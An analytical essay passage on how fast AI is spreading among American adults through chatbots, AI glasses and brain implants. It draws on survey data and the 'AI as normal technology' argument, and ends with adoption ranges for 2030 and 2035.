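Hardware history is a poor guide to how fast software spreads, mainly because software's own speed varies so widely. It is irrelevant to the early spread of chatbots, since nobody had to buy, charge or wear anything to try ChatGPT. A better comparison is with other services that ran on devices people already owned. By Edison Research's figures, social media use rose from 10% of Americans in 2008 to 53% in 2011, while monthly podcast listening took from 2008 to 2024 to rise from 9% to 47%, although anyone with a smartphone could listen free. Chatbots have spread more like social media so far, but podcasts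 show that a service can spread slowly even when people don't need a new device.

Unlike a gadget, software can spread without people choosing to adopt it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, more than use chatbots. People see these summaries because search companies added them to the results page.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that change will be slower. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it, and reorganising work around those products, and argue that the last step sets the pace. Electric motors did little for factories until owners redesigned the buildings around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that chatbots have spread as fast as the headlines suggest. An American survey found that about 40% of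 adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They add that it is unfair to compare early sales of personal computers with sign-ups for a free website, because the computers were expensive.

Good evidence supports their view. Only 24% of American adults use a chatbot daily, half the share who use one at all. The Korean study found that generative AI saved its users 3.8% of their time, and that workers used the savings to lighten their workload rather than produce more. The share of Americans who think they interact with AI at least several times a day has grown slowly, from about 28% in December 2022 to 36% in February 2026.

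However, their argument is mostly about AI changing the economy, which requires institutions to change. A person who asks a chatbot how to word a difficult message needs no one's permission. AI mediation of private life can therefore spread much faster than AI in hospitals or courts without contradicting their argument.

For worn devices, the main question is whether they will spread at the smartphone's speed or the smartwatch's. The smartphone replaced something most people already carried. Pew found that about 85% of adults had a cellphone in 2009, and mobile operators subsidised the new phones. AI glasses replace ordinary glasses for some buyers, but the consumer site Security.org found in *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026) that only about a quarter of wearers use them for vision correction. For everyone else they are an extra device, like a smartwatch or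 smart speaker, and neither of those has passed 40% adoption in the United States. Earbuds and watches complicate the comparison, because millions of people already wear them and a software update can add an AI assistant.

On a call with investors in July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that people without AI glasses, or some other way to interact with AI, would probably be at a significant cognitive disadvantage. His reasoning resembles Tony Fadell's case for an OpenAI device, since glasses let an assistant see and hear what the wearer does all day. That is an advantage, especially for someone whose hands are busy.

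Zuckerberg's claim is much weaker, though, because it exempts people who have another way to interact with AI, as half of American adults already do. Like the AI pins, glasses would have to be more useful than a phone with the same assistant. Sales so far don't show that they are, since people can buy them just for the camera and headphones. Zuckerberg also gave no date, and he runs the company that sells most of the glasses. The milder claim that people who use AI will have an advantage over those who don't is more plausible. Among chatbot users, 61% told Pew that chatbots help their productivity and 9% said they hurt it.

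While brain implants remain medical devices, the adoption of cochlear implants is the best available base rate for how fast they will spread. No good base rate exists for their use in healthy people, because surgeons have never routinely implanted a device to give healthy people faster access to information.

### Accepting a device, owning it and using it

Ownership of a technology can be high while acceptance is low, or the reverse. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots, at 66%, and also the most pessimistic about AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of them expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, while 14% expect it to do good. Among all adults, 63% think AI is advancing too quickly. Disapproval evidently does little to stop people from using free software that saves them time.

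Interest in a product is a poor guide to ownership. S&P Global (2025) found that 40% of respondents to an online survey were interested in buying a VR headset, even though the VR market had lost most of its momentum over the previous two years. Interest in smart glasses was about 7 points higher. The sample leaned towards early adopters, which makes the gap between interest and sales look wider than it is. In Forrester's quick poll of about 400 people on the day Meta announced its display glasses, 20% wanted to learn more but only 6% were likely to buy.

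Brain implants meet the most resistance. In a Pew survey of more than 10,000 American adults in November 2021, 78% said they would not want a chip in their brain to process information faster. In 2016, 66% said no to a similar question, so familiarity had not made people keener, although the wording differed. Most people favoured implants that would help paralysed patients move. The objection is to enhancement, the market on which Musk's forecast of millions of users depends. The fifth of adults who said they would want one is also an upper limit, because it is easier to say yes to a hypothetical free chip than to have surgery.

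The people who object to camera glasses are mostly those who might be recorded. Security.org's survey found that 78% of women and 65% of men worry about secret recording, and that 85% of adults favour a law requiring a visible signal while the glasses record. Young adults were twice as likely as the general population to say they had changed their public behaviour because of such glasses. Yet only 20% of adults were very confident that they could recognise a pair, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Most Americans worry about being secretly recorded by smart wearables* (2026). Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026) reports that some schools, courts, restaurants and venues have begun to ban them, and that the hacker conference DEF CON reportedly told people with prescription pairs to bring other eyewear. Such bans may limit how many people eventually buy the glasses, since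 having to carry a second pair makes them less appealing.

AI-written messages are even harder to spot than cameras. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman asked thousands of people whether a person or an AI had written short self-descriptions, such as dating profiles. The participants did barely better than chance because they relied on misleading cues. For example, they took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer.

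People still dislike receiving messages they think AI wrote. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein et al., 2023), pairs of strangers discussed a policy question by text, sometimes with AI-suggested replies available. The suggestions made messages faster and more positive. Participants rated their partners as more cooperative when those partners used more suggestions, but gave lower ratings to partners they suspected of using them. These results suggest that disapproval will do little to slow the spread of AI-written messages, because the lower ratings depend on suspicion and people suspect the wrong messages. Disapproval may instead make people trust each other's writing less. The experiments predate the models of 2026, which write more fluently.

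Asking a machine for advice is a more intimate kind of AI mediation, and it is more common among young adults. Gottfried and colleagues found that one in five adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support or advice, or about three in ten of the chatbot users in that age group. Among all adults, one in ten use chatbots this way, 20% ask them for medical advice and 4% use them for companionship. It is uncertain whether young adults will keep the habit. If they do, the share of all adults who use chatbots for support or advice will rise as this generation ages, but if people mostly do this while they are young, the share will stay near its present level.

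### Rough ranges for 2030 and 2035

These ranges are for adults in the United States and apply if each route follows the precedents that fit it best. A war, a recession or a much better product could take the outcome outside them.

| Route | What counts | 2026 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software on phones and computers | Uses a chatbot daily | 24% | 35–70% | 50–90% |
| New worn devices | Regularly wears AI glasses | About 2% | 5–20% | 10–40% |
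| Implants | Has an implanted BCI | A few dozen people | Under 0.01% | Under 0.1% |

For software, the low end assumes that daily use grows as slowly as podcast listening did (*r* = 0.14), and the high end assumes that it grows as fast as ChatGPT use has since 2023 (*r* = 0.49). Both assume that use levels off at 90%, about where smartphone use did. The figures leave out people who only read AI summaries in search results, so they understate how many people AI reaches.

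The low end of the range for glasses follows the slower smartwatch path. The high end uses the smartphone's growth rate but caps adoption at 40%, because no separate worn device or smart speaker has yet passed that level. Without the cap, AI glasses would reach about 83% of adults by the end of 2035. Adoption that high would probably require glasses to replace the phone, and current models still depend on one.

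For implants, the 2030 limit of 0.01% of adults is about 27,000 people, more than Neuralink would reach even if it met its own targets. The 2035 limit assumes that Neuralink performs 20,000 operations in 2031, all on Americans, and that the number of operations then grows 26% a year, as it did for laser eye surgery. That would total roughly 170,000 people, or about 0.06% of adults. If approval takes as long as it did for NeuroPace's epilepsy implant, the total in 2035 is more likely to be a few thousand people, nearly all with severe disabilities.
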